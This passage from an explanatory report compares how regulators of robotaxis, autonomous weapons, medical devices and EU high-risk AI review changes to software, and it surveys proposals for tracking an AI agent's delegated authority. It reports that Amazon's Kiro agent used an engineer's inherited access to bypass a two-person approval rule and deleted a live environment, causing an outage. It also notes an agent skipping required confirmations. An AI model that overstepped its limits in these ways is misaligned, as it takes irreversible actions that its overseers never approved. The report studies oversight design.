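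Waymo's 2024 approvals covered freeways, but the company didn't offer freeway rides to the general public until November 2025. Airports control access to their own roads and issue separate permits. San José and San Francisco airports each gave Waymo a permit in September 2025. San Francisco's airport required Waymo to test with a specialist in the car, then with employees as passengers, before it could carry the public.

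### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was ahead of Waymo at first. In June 2022 it became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in California, but only on some San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog. On 10 August 2023 the commissioners let it expand to the whole city at all hours. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

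On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them video that ended when the car first stopped, and the officials learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers it hired to investigate later concluded that its staff had probably played the full video, but over a faulty internet connection, and had not told the officials about the dragging, hoping that the video would "speak for itself".

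The DMV received the complete footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended Cruise's passenger permits the same day. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following month.

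The DMV could legally have stopped the service at once, but it took 22 days to do so, mainly because it lacked the facts. Cruise owned the car, the cameras and the recordings. If another agency hadn't known about the dragging, the DMV might have taken much longer to find out. A regulator that relies on a company's evidence to grant a permit may have to rely on the same company to decide whether to withdraw it.

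The 2026 rules partly address this. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The DMV can also demand video and other records after an incident, and can suspend the company's permit if it doesn't respond. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before a suspension, but in urgent cases it can suspend a permit immediately. The company can then request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime. The company must then satisfy the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

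A suspension can also last indefinitely without becoming a revocation. In August 2026, CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still listed three Cruise permits as suspended, long after the company had abandoned the business. The list showed only Waymo with an active permit to charge for driverless rides. Suspending that permit would stop all paid driverless rides in California, which could make regulators more reluctant to act than they were with Cruise. The new rules allow the DMV to take the milder step of cutting a company's fleet, area or hours, or requiring a person in the car. It can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard.

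### Texas adds an authorization

Texas, by contrast, passed a law in 2017 that let companies run driverless cars without a state permit if the cars could obey traffic laws, met federal standards, carried insurance and had a recording device. The law also barred cities from adding their own rules. Tesla could therefore start its robotaxi service in Austin and later remove the safety monitors without the state's permission.

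In June 2025 the governor of Texas signed Senate Bill 2807, which requires commercial driverless vehicles at Level 4 or 5 to have authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The law took effect that September, but companies didn't need the authorization until 28 May 2026, after the department had written its rules. The requirement also covers existing services, including Tesla's and Waymo's in Austin.

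The applicant must state that its vehicles meet conditions similar to those in the 2017 law and can stop safely if the driving system fails. It must also give police and firefighters instructions for dealing with the cars. Texas doesn't require a set number of test miles, a separate permit to charge fares or a new application for each city. The department can restrict, suspend or cancel an authorization if a company's cars endanger the public.

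Texas now requires driverless car companies to get state authorization, but its check is weaker than California's because it relies mainly on the company's own statements and happens only once. The more important change may be that the state can now withdraw authorization, which it could not do before because it did not issue any.

### Cars that never need a permit

California's permits apply only to cars at Level 3 and above. Tesla's FSD is driver assistance, which falls below Level 3, so owners can use it anywhere in the state, at any hour, even though the DMV has never approved the software. Tesla doesn't have to file anything when it improves FSD or relaxes its checks on the driver.

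The same distinction affects paid rides. Tesla carries passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area with an employee at the wheel and FSD switched on. It does so under an ordinary charter permit, which the CPUC treats as covering human drivers only. Tesla holds the DMV's permit for testing with a driver, but in August 2026 it was not on the CPUC's list of companies allowed to carry passengers in autonomous vehicles, even for free. California therefore doesn't let Tesla run the driverless service it offers in Austin. But Tesla can charge for rides in which software does most of the driving, whereas Waymo, with a safety driver at the wheel, had to carry passengers for free until it got a further permit.

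Exempting systems that require a supervising driver from DMV review is defensible. Millions of cars have driver assistance, and the DMV couldn't review every system that keeps a car in its lane. A supervising driver can also correct the system's mistakes. But a company that avoids review by requiring a supervising driver can still relax its monitoring of that driver.

The DMV doesn't have to accept a company's classification. In 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they weren't autonomous because a person had to monitor them. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took them to Arizona.

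The current definition, in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, includes cars "designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3 or above. To decide whether a car qualifies, the DMV can use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and news coverage. The DMV could arguably apply this wording to Tesla's FSD, because Tesla plans to let owners stop supervising it. But the definition also requires that a car be able to drive without a person monitoring it, and Tesla tells its customers that their cars cannot do this.

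So far the California DMV has acted against Tesla's advertising but has not required a permit for its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. In December 2025 it ruled that Tesla had misled customers with the name Autopilot and its claims about self-driving. It threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days, then dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla did not have to change the software or submit it for approval.

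## Approval rules for weapons, medical devices and high-risk AI

California's rules list the changes that require a driverless car company to apply again. Rules for weapons, medical devices and some uses of AI in Europe also name who must approve a system. As with driverless cars, the software keeps changing after it is approved, which made these rules difficult to write.

### Which weapons need senior approval

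US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, but it requires senior officials to approve some of them. The rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive the department first issued in 2012.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. But if the operator sends out a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model, the weapon is selecting the targets.

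An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, three officials must again all approve it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

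At the development stage, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also stop or request input from the operator if it cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area. The officials also require a preliminary legal review and plans for testing. At the fielding stage, they look for results from tests under realistic conditions and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

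According to the Congressional Research Service, "appropriate" human judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling each shot. Officials can therefore approve a weapon that nobody supervises while it attacks.

The definition of fielding includes prototypes once troops use them in operations. Tesla could give customers driving software labelled "Beta", but a similar label would not exempt a weapon from approval. But formal development begins only after the preliminary design, so engineers can do a lot of work before they need the first approval.

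### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
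- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The exemptions for defence exist because a ship's crew, for example, may have only seconds to stop several incoming missiles, too little time to choose each target by hand. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, and the department's acquisition rules must require someone to document why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding.

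The directive does not apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems that are not weapons. An AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network would therefore not need the three officials' approval under this directive, however little supervision it had.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of an official involved in the reviews. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a review once the emergency is over. The separate requirement to test the weapon still applies. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

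### When a modified weapon goes back for review

A modified version of a weapon that passed the senior review must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. A modification that makes an ordinary weapon autonomous also needs review, unless the new use is exempt. Commanders need approval to modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that goes beyond the exemption.

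In principle, this stops a series of small changes from escaping review, because each version is compared with the approved weapon, not with the version before it. California measures increases in a driverless car's speed in the same way, but its rule uses a number, while the directive relies on the word "substantially". The military branch that owns the weapon first judges whether a change meets that standard. It can ask a working group of officials from across the department for advice but does not have to.

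Smaller changes still need testing. After the first operational tests, engineers must check that any further change has not weakened critical safety features, and a change in how the weapon moves between operating states may require tests of the whole system. The weapon can pass all these tests without the three officials reviewing it again.

Suppose the operator of an armed drone picks every target. One update lets the software rank possible targets, and a second makes it aim at the highest-ranked one, so the operator only has to press a button. The drone would still be semi-autonomous after both updates, because software may find and prioritise targets as long as the operator decides which to attack. A third update lets the drone fire unless the operator objects within ten seconds. This makes the drone autonomous, even though the operator is watching, and the update would need senior review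 unless the drone were used only for one of the exempt kinds of defence.

The directive therefore covers an update that removes the operator's approval, but not updates that make it easier to approve without thinking. An operator who receives forty recommendations in an hour and accepts nearly all of them is still formally selecting the targets. The tired testers in Anthropic's study are a reason to worry about operators approving without thinking, although soldiers are better trained and know that lives depend on their answers.

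*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under that definition, the software that ranked the drone's targets would matter to the review even if a person pressed the button.

Outsiders can learn little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Defense Department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Either the department was not building weapons that required it, or developers kept their designs within the exemptions. In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress now requires an annual report to its defence committees on the approval and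 deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

In October 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a congressional watchdog's report in which officials said that weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. This does not mean that any weapon skipped the senior review. But the directive requires weapons to comply with the department's AI principles, so the officials who approve them need to know whether the projects comply.

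### The order to rewrite the directive

The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the thresholds in the 2023 text may be out of date.

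A yearly review makes sense because software changes quickly, and officials need to check whether the definitions still cover the weapons they were written for. But each review is also a chance to loosen the rules. The memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight", but also for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked what the department would do to reduce them if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

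The department must notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. It can otherwise rewrite its own rule, though a Senate committee has proposed putting the review into law. The directive requires the department's operational testing office to set standards for testing changes made to a weapon after its first operational tests. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

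The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Workspace administrators had no such veto over "skills" in Chrome.

### Approving a medical device's future changes in advance

The FDA reviews many medical devices before a company may sell them. If the company later makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. For most devices, the company first judges whether a change is that significant, and it records its reasons if it decides not to apply.

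This arrangement is reasonable for a pump that changes every few years but awkward for software that learns from data. A company may find that its model does poorly on scans from one brand of machine, retrain it in a month, and then need much longer to get the better version through review. It might leave the flaw in place to avoid the paperwork, or persuade itself that the change was too small to matter.

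The FDA can authorize future changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes in its original application, along with the tests they must pass. If the FDA authorizes the device with the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that this is particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that the final guidance covers AI-enabled software generally, while the draft covered only machine learning.

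In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes and how they will be developed, tested and released, and to assess their impact.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. It helps a nurse or doctor take ultrasound pictures of the heart by showing how to move the probe. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.

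The details of the following plan for such a device are invented, to show what each part does.

**Description of modifications.** The company wants to retrain the model on more scans, so that users get usable pictures more often, and to support one more type of probe. It states the performance it expects after each change. It cannot reserve a general right to improve the software. King & Spalding, another law firm, quotes an FDA draft for medical devices in general, under which a plan "should include only a few, specific modifications" that the company can test.

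Under the modification protocol, the company will collect new scans from five hospitals and keep the test scans separate from those used for training. Cardiologists will rate the images without knowing which version of the software guided each scan. The company will release the new version only if at least 97% of the images are usable and the results are no worse for women or older patients. It cannot lower the 97% threshold after seeing the result. The protocol also covers how the company will tell users about the update and watch for problems afterwards.

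**Impact assessment.** The company assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, retraining the model mostly on scans from the old probe could make its directions worse for the new probe.

The assessment should compare the changed device with the device before any of the changes. This prevents what statisticians call biocreep. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the previous one, the share of usable scans could fall from 98% to 88% over ten updates, even though every update passed its test.

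The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists changes that do not belong in a plan: corrections for safety problems or recalls, new groups of patients, and most changes that may need new clinical data. If Caption Guidance had been authorized only for adults, its maker could not use the plan to extend it to children. The maker also could not use the plan to let the software diagnose heart disease, because that would change what the device is for. A company can hardly write a test in advance for a defect it did not foresee, so it makes sense to exclude recall fixes even when speed matters.

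The plan becomes part of the device's authorization. A company that makes a listed change without following the protocol is acting outside that authorization, so the tests are binding, unlike a promise in a blog post.

Such a plan suits software that changes often because the FDA decides on the limits and tests once, and the company can then work at its own speed within them. The limits serve the same purpose as the ceiling in Shajari's design for AI agents. The main weakness is that the company runs the tests and the FDA does not check each result before release. The method also works only where someone can define success in advance. A maker of heart-scanning software can count usable pictures, but the maker of a general office assistant would struggle to list the few specific ways next year's model will differ.

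### What counts as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from a system's *intended purpose*, which is the use its provider intends. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Its instructions, advertising and technical documents count as evidence of the intended purpose. A *deployer* is an organisation or person using the system for work.

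An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside assessment, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes choosing job applicants, deciding who can get public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and running critical infrastructure. A listed system is exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task or otherwise poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

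The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed these rules. The rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, from 2 August 2028, a year later. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. As of December 2026, therefore, providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to meet the human oversight requirements.

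Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The amount of oversight must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

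Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. A bank could let a system make routine credit decisions if trained staff could monitor it and reverse its decisions. But a provider could not comply merely by adding a stop button that staff have no time to use, because the oversight has to be effective.

### An office agent gains the power to pay

Suppose a European company uses an agent that answers email, prepares documents and keeps a calendar. The provider then adds a feature that lets the agent pay invoices from the company's bank account.

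The agent is probably not high-risk, either before or after the change, because neither general office work nor sending payments is on the Act's high-risk list. The Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14 and those on modifications, would therefore not apply, so they would not require anyone to notice that the agent can now spend the company's money. Payment law still applies and normally requires a bank to verify that the payer authorized a transfer, but this check does not cover the agent's total authority.

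Suppose a welfare office uses the same agent to decide who qualifies for a housing benefit. Assessing eligibility for benefits is on the list, so the agent would be high-risk even if a clerk made every payment by hand. A change of purpose can therefore bring an agent under the rules without giving it any new power.

Whoever makes that change may take on new duties. If the provider sold the agent for general office work and the welfare office used it to judge benefit claims, the office could become the legal provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to carry out the assessment and prepare the documents, and it might not realise this. The original provider would usually have to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

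Suppose the provider of a high-risk agent designed and assessed it for benefit decisions, and later let it send the money too. The agent needs a new assessment if this change is a *substantial modification*. That is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either alters the purpose the system was assessed for or affects its compliance with requirements such as Article 14.

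There is a good argument that the new power would qualify. If the agent only recommended a decision, a clerk could catch an error before the family lost its rent money or someone else received it. Once the agent pays by itself, the old checks may come too late, and the provider would have to show that the new ones work. If a clerk still had to approve each payment, the provider could more plausibly argue that nothing in the original assessment had changed.

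The provider could avoid a new assessment by planning for payments from the start. The Act resembles the FDA's approach here. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in detail in the technical documents are not substantial modifications. A statement that the agent "may gain further tools" should not be enough.

The important difference is that the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before authorizing the device, while for most uses on the AI Act's list, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. So the provider would write the plan for payments, decide it was adequate, and later judge whether the new feature had stayed within it. National authorities can investigate and order corrections, but would generally do so afterwards.

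The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious problems. If the welfare office's own technicians connected the agent to the bank, they might be the ones making the substantial modification, and the office would then take over the provider's duties. This depends largely on whether the provider had already assessed and documented that connection as an option.

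If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, they generally cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the welfare office, must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. But a private employer could keep using an old system to rank job applicants, with small updates, as long as none of them significantly changed its design.

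### What triggers a new decision

| | Weapons directive (2023 text) | FDA change plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review depends on | Whether the weapon can select and attack targets by itself | Whether the product is a medical device that needs authorization | Whether the purpose or product is high-risk |
| A change needs review if | It goes substantially beyond what officials approved | It is outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or changes the intended use | The provider had not planned it, and it affects compliance or alters the purpose |
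| Who judges this first | The military branch that owns the weapon | The manufacturer | Usually the provider |
| Who makes the new decision | Three senior officials | The FDA | Usually the provider |
| Likeliest way to escape | Keep an operator who approves nearly everything | Call an unplanned change insignificant | Keep a general purpose while adding powers |

In all three regimes, the organisation that wants a change first judges whether it needs review, as a carmaker does under European type approval. This is hard to avoid because no regulator could look at every update. The wording of the threshold therefore matters, because an organisation can more easily convince itself that a change falls short of "substantially" than dismiss a failed numerical test.

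The three thresholds also apply differently to the same change. Suppose an update lets software act without a person's approval. If the software is part of a weapon that attacks people, the update makes the weapon autonomous, and three officials must approve it unless they obtain a waiver. If the update lets a medical device deliver a dose it used to only recommend, the change falls well outside a plan for retraining the device's model, so the maker would have to return to the FDA. A provider of a high-risk system in the EU would have to consider whether the update had weakened human oversight, and would usually make that judgment itself. The EU's high-risk rules would not require anyone to consider this for the office agent that pays invoices.

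## Ways to track how much authority has been handed over

When nobody is required to keep track of everything an agent may do, people often learn that it has too much authority only after something goes wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, into twelve overlapping kinds of failure. In each incident, a deployed system failed the people using or encountering it. The paper's definition of agents is broad and includes chatbots and voice assistants. In 44 of the incidents, a permission granted for one purpose had spread to other activities or remained in place after the conditions that justified it had ended.

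One of the 44 involved Amazon's Kiro. In December 2025, Kiro was working on a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements afterwards. People had decided to give the engineer this access and to assign Kiro the bug, but neither decision was about whether Kiro should be able to change a live system alone.

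The 44 incidents make up about 6% of the collection, but that share is a poor guide to how common the problem is, because the databases contain what people noticed and reported. They miss any forgotten permission that has not yet caused harm. Wang and colleagues also found that the reports rarely give consistent details of an agent's approval settings, the scope of its actions or whether it ran in the background. As a result, outsiders often can't work out how much authority the agent had, even after a failure.

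Catching such failures earlier requires both a record of what an agent is currently allowed to do and an occasion to reconsider those permissions. Most proposals provide only one.

### Identifiers, logs and live monitoring

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses three ways to find out who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them.

An agent identifier marks an agent's output or requests so that others know they are dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. On a request to a website, it could be a short line of text that the user never sees. The identifier could point to an "agent card" listing the agent's tools, permissions, goals, user, developer and past incidents. A bank could use the card to turn away agents that don't meet its security standards. A regulator investigating a scam could use it to find the company running the agent and ask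 it to shut the agent down. If the card listed every permission and someone updated it after each new grant, it would come close to a record of all the authority handed over to the agent.

Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, including its use of tools. Both the company that runs the agent and the services it uses can keep them. Logs help investigators trace harm to its cause, but they are a poor guide to how much authority an agent holds, because they record only what it has done. If an assistant has had permission to send email for a year but has never sent any, the log won't show that permission.

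Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop them. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. If an agent moves a large sum or starts many sub-agents, Chan and colleagues suggest pausing it until its user confirms, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. Like a log, a monitor detects authority only when the agent uses it, but it may do so in time to prevent harm.

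All three measures are easiest to apply for a company that runs agents as a service. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home can avoid them. Cloud providers might notice very large deployments, but they would not notice a single assistant with too many permissions.

### Scoring an agent from its code

An agent's code shows some of what the agent can do before anyone runs it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, as low, middle or high on five things: the actions an application can take, how isolated its environment is, how freely its agents interact, how often it consults a person, and how easily someone can observe it. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never.

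Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight received the highest autonomy rating for actions because they could run code, and so do almost anything that software can do. Seven received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement because they had agents that never consulted the user. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for actions, at 0.30, partly because developers add their own tools or combine the AutoGen framework with others. This low agreement matters because a record of an agent's authority depends most on its list of possible actions.

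Scoring an agent's code takes few resources and could help compare many agents, or successive versions of one. If an update removed the step in which an agent consults its user, the score would change before anyone installed the update. But code shows only what the developer built, not whether a user later connected a work mailbox or clicked "don't ask again". Feng and colleagues also object that scoring code doesn't capture how the user and agent interact in practice.

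### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level an agent may reach on their scale of user roles. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The certifier, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would then run its own private tests.

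A certificate would cover a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. Changing any of these could invalidate it, and the developer would then have to apply for renewal, with a faster procedure for minor changes. The developer would therefore need approval from outside the company to add a tool that can alter a database. By contrast, a medical device maker with an advance change plan can make the listed changes without applying again.

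To find an agent's level, the certifier would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it failed too many, a person would help by approving or rejecting its actions, then by giving advice, and so on until the agent reached the required success rate. This procedure measures how little help the agent needs to succeed, but it doesn't show that the agent always asks for confirmation when it should. An agent that skipped 6% of its required confirmations, as the second version of Operator did in OpenAI's test, might still complete every task.

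The idea is untested and would be hard to apply to consumer assistants. Every user connects a different mix of accounts, and no certifier could examine each one. The certifier would have to certify broad types of configuration instead, and the assistant would have to block any connection that its certified type didn't cover.

### What vendors can count

The companies that run the models have the most data on how people use agents. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had a Claude model score individual tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores for similar actions. Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent business messages scored 7.5 for autonomy but 1.7 for risk.

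These scores can't show an agent's total authority, because Anthropic has "no reliable way" to link its business customers' separate requests into one agent's session. If an agent reads an email in one request and sends one an hour later, Anthropic may not be able to tell that the same agent did both. Each action can look harmless even when the combination is dangerous. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer's staff review the result, or whether a trade that Claude orders takes place.

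Claude Code is an exception, and a later Anthropic analysis of it covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people. But an assistant that uses models from several companies would leave part of its history with each of them. Anthropic has called for joint industry research on how to link requests without violating users' privacy.

Vendors also choose which questions to ask of their data. Anthropic has begun to give outsiders some access, and its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR.

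### The privacy objection

A persistent identifier on every request would solve much of Anthropic's problem, but it would also make people easier to track. Chan and colleagues warn that once agents act for people in many parts of life, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. An assistant's log could contain medical appointments, bank details, and messages from friends who never agreed to be logged. A company that runs agents for millions of people would hold all of these records in one place, where the company or a government could misuse them. Some business customers already insist that vendors keep no logs of their requests.

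Chan and colleagues propose limiting data collection according to how risky an agent's work is. Most researchers and officials would receive only totals, or records without names. An investigator who needed to identify someone would have to give a compelling reason and perhaps get an independent party's approval. These limits help only if the people who hold the data respect them.

The objection is much stronger against logs of what an agent read and wrote than against a list of its permissions. An entry such as "may send email since July, last used in October" reveals far less than the emails themselves. But the list might still show that someone had connected a fertility clinic's patient portal. The safest arrangement would be for the user to keep the list and the vendor to hold only what it needs to enforce the permissions.

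### Grants that expire or shrink

A list of old permissions is not much use if nobody has to review it. One remedy is to make permissions expire automatically. Many apps get access to people's accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets an app act for a user without having the password. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that the terms of this access stay fixed once granted, even if circumstances change.

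One approach would treat each grant of authority to an agent as a contract whose conditions the system checks at every use. A grant might expire after ten seconds, or apply only inside the company's network. If the agent passed work to another agent, the second agent would get at most the same authority and usually less, such as permission to edit proposals but not budgets. These checks would supplement an organisation's existing access rules, and an action would have to satisfy both.

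Agents would also have their own identities instead of acting under a person's. In the AWS incident, Kiro would then have had only the access the engineer delegated to fix the bug. This would have prevented the outage if the engineer had delegated little access, but not if they had found it easier to delegate everything.

If twenty grants expire every month, the user gets twenty renewal requests and will probably stop reading them, as often happens with permission prompts. It would be better to end a grant when its task is finished or after a long period without use, because those expiries cause little inconvenience.

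An expiry date is also a crude way to end a grant of authority, because the justification may disappear much sooner. Shajari's continuous authorization requires the evidence for an agent's authority to be both valid and applicable. If a trading agent was tested in calm markets, the results are still valid during a crash, but they no longer apply.

Shajari's system also handles approvals that go out of date while an action is waiting. It numbers each state of the agent's authority. Suppose the system approves and queues an order under state 41. Before the order goes out, the system lowers the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence, which creates state 42. The software at the exit then rejects the order because it has the old number. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, describes the same danger in an agent that buys supplies. A manager lowers the spending limit, but the agent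 completes a purchase under the earlier approval.

This protection works only if the system detects the relevant change. It also doesn't check whether actions that are acceptable separately become harmful when several agents combine them, a problem Shajari leaves to future work.

### A check before autonomy expands

Good supervision can make an agent look ready for less supervision, an effect Azevedo (2026) calls *masking* in *Minimal Oversight*. Suppose an agent gets two thirds of its work right and a reviewer catches and fixes 70% of the errors. About 90% of the finished work is then correct. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the agent no longer needs a reviewer, but without one the share of correct work would fall back to two thirds.

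Anyone deciding whether to loosen supervision should therefore evaluate the agent's work as it was before anyone corrected it. For an email assistant, this means counting how many drafts the user had to change, not how many sent messages caused complaints.

Azevedo also proposes a calculation to make before giving a system more autonomy:

B = C − p − λH

Here C is the best quality the system can reach with its current reviewers, p is the lowest acceptable quality, and H is the complexity of the work, measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely routes adds one bit. λ is the quality lost for each added bit, which was about 0.02 in Azevedo's simulations. If B is negative, the system can't meet the standard no matter how its owner divides the reviewers' time, so the owner needs a better agent, better reviewers or a simpler job.

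For example, suppose a system can get 95% of its work right and its owner requires 90%. The margin of 0.05 covers 2.5 bits of added complexity, so the owner could let the system make two more yes-or-no choices alone, but not three. The formula is a local approximation, and the owner would have to measure λ for each system. The formula also treats errors as chance events, whereas someone who hides instructions in an email is trying to cause a particular error.

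### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions an agent may take without asking. In slightly simplified notation:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

A is the set of all actions available to the agent. The envelope D contains every action a in A that passes all four tests (∧ means "and"). The action must fit what the person asked for (σ), rest on permitted and current information (ε), follow an allowed procedure (π), and fall within the agent's authority (ι).

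In one example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may hold a seat and draft a notification by itself if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same, the fare rises by no more than $200, and the seat data are less than 15 minutes old. It must refer an international trip or a larger fare increase to a person. A second version of the formula covers cases where the agent can't be certain that an action passes these tests, and it requires more confidence for more serious actions.

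The envelope also has a rule for sequences of steps, which matters more for cumulative delegation. Every step must be inside the envelope, and the whole sequence must pass a further test, G. For example, a company might allow an employee to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. Checking each step separately would not catch an employee who did both.

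Ordinary users are unlikely to write these tests well. In the experiment with simulated agents, people who could write standing rules mostly chose "ask". Vendors and employers would probably have to supply most of an envelope, leaving users to adjust a few limits.

The table shows how far the four proposals for reconsidering or limiting authority have got.

| Proposal | What limits the agent or prompts a new decision | Tests so far |
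|---|---|---|
| Conditional grants (Ibrahim and Li) | A condition fails, or the agent goes beyond its scope | Formal proofs, and speed tests on large synthetic permission models |
| Continuous authorization (Shajari) | The supporting evidence no longer applies | Scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker |
| Feasibility check (Azevedo) | The quality margin falls below zero | Simulations and one partly realistic, reconstructed workflow |
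| Delegation envelope (Armesto and Kolb) | An action or sequence falls outside the envelope | None, though the paper designs a benchmark |

These tests show that some of the mechanisms work. None followed users of an assistant over months, so nobody knows whether people would make better decisions if a system asked them again.

### Standards for agent identity

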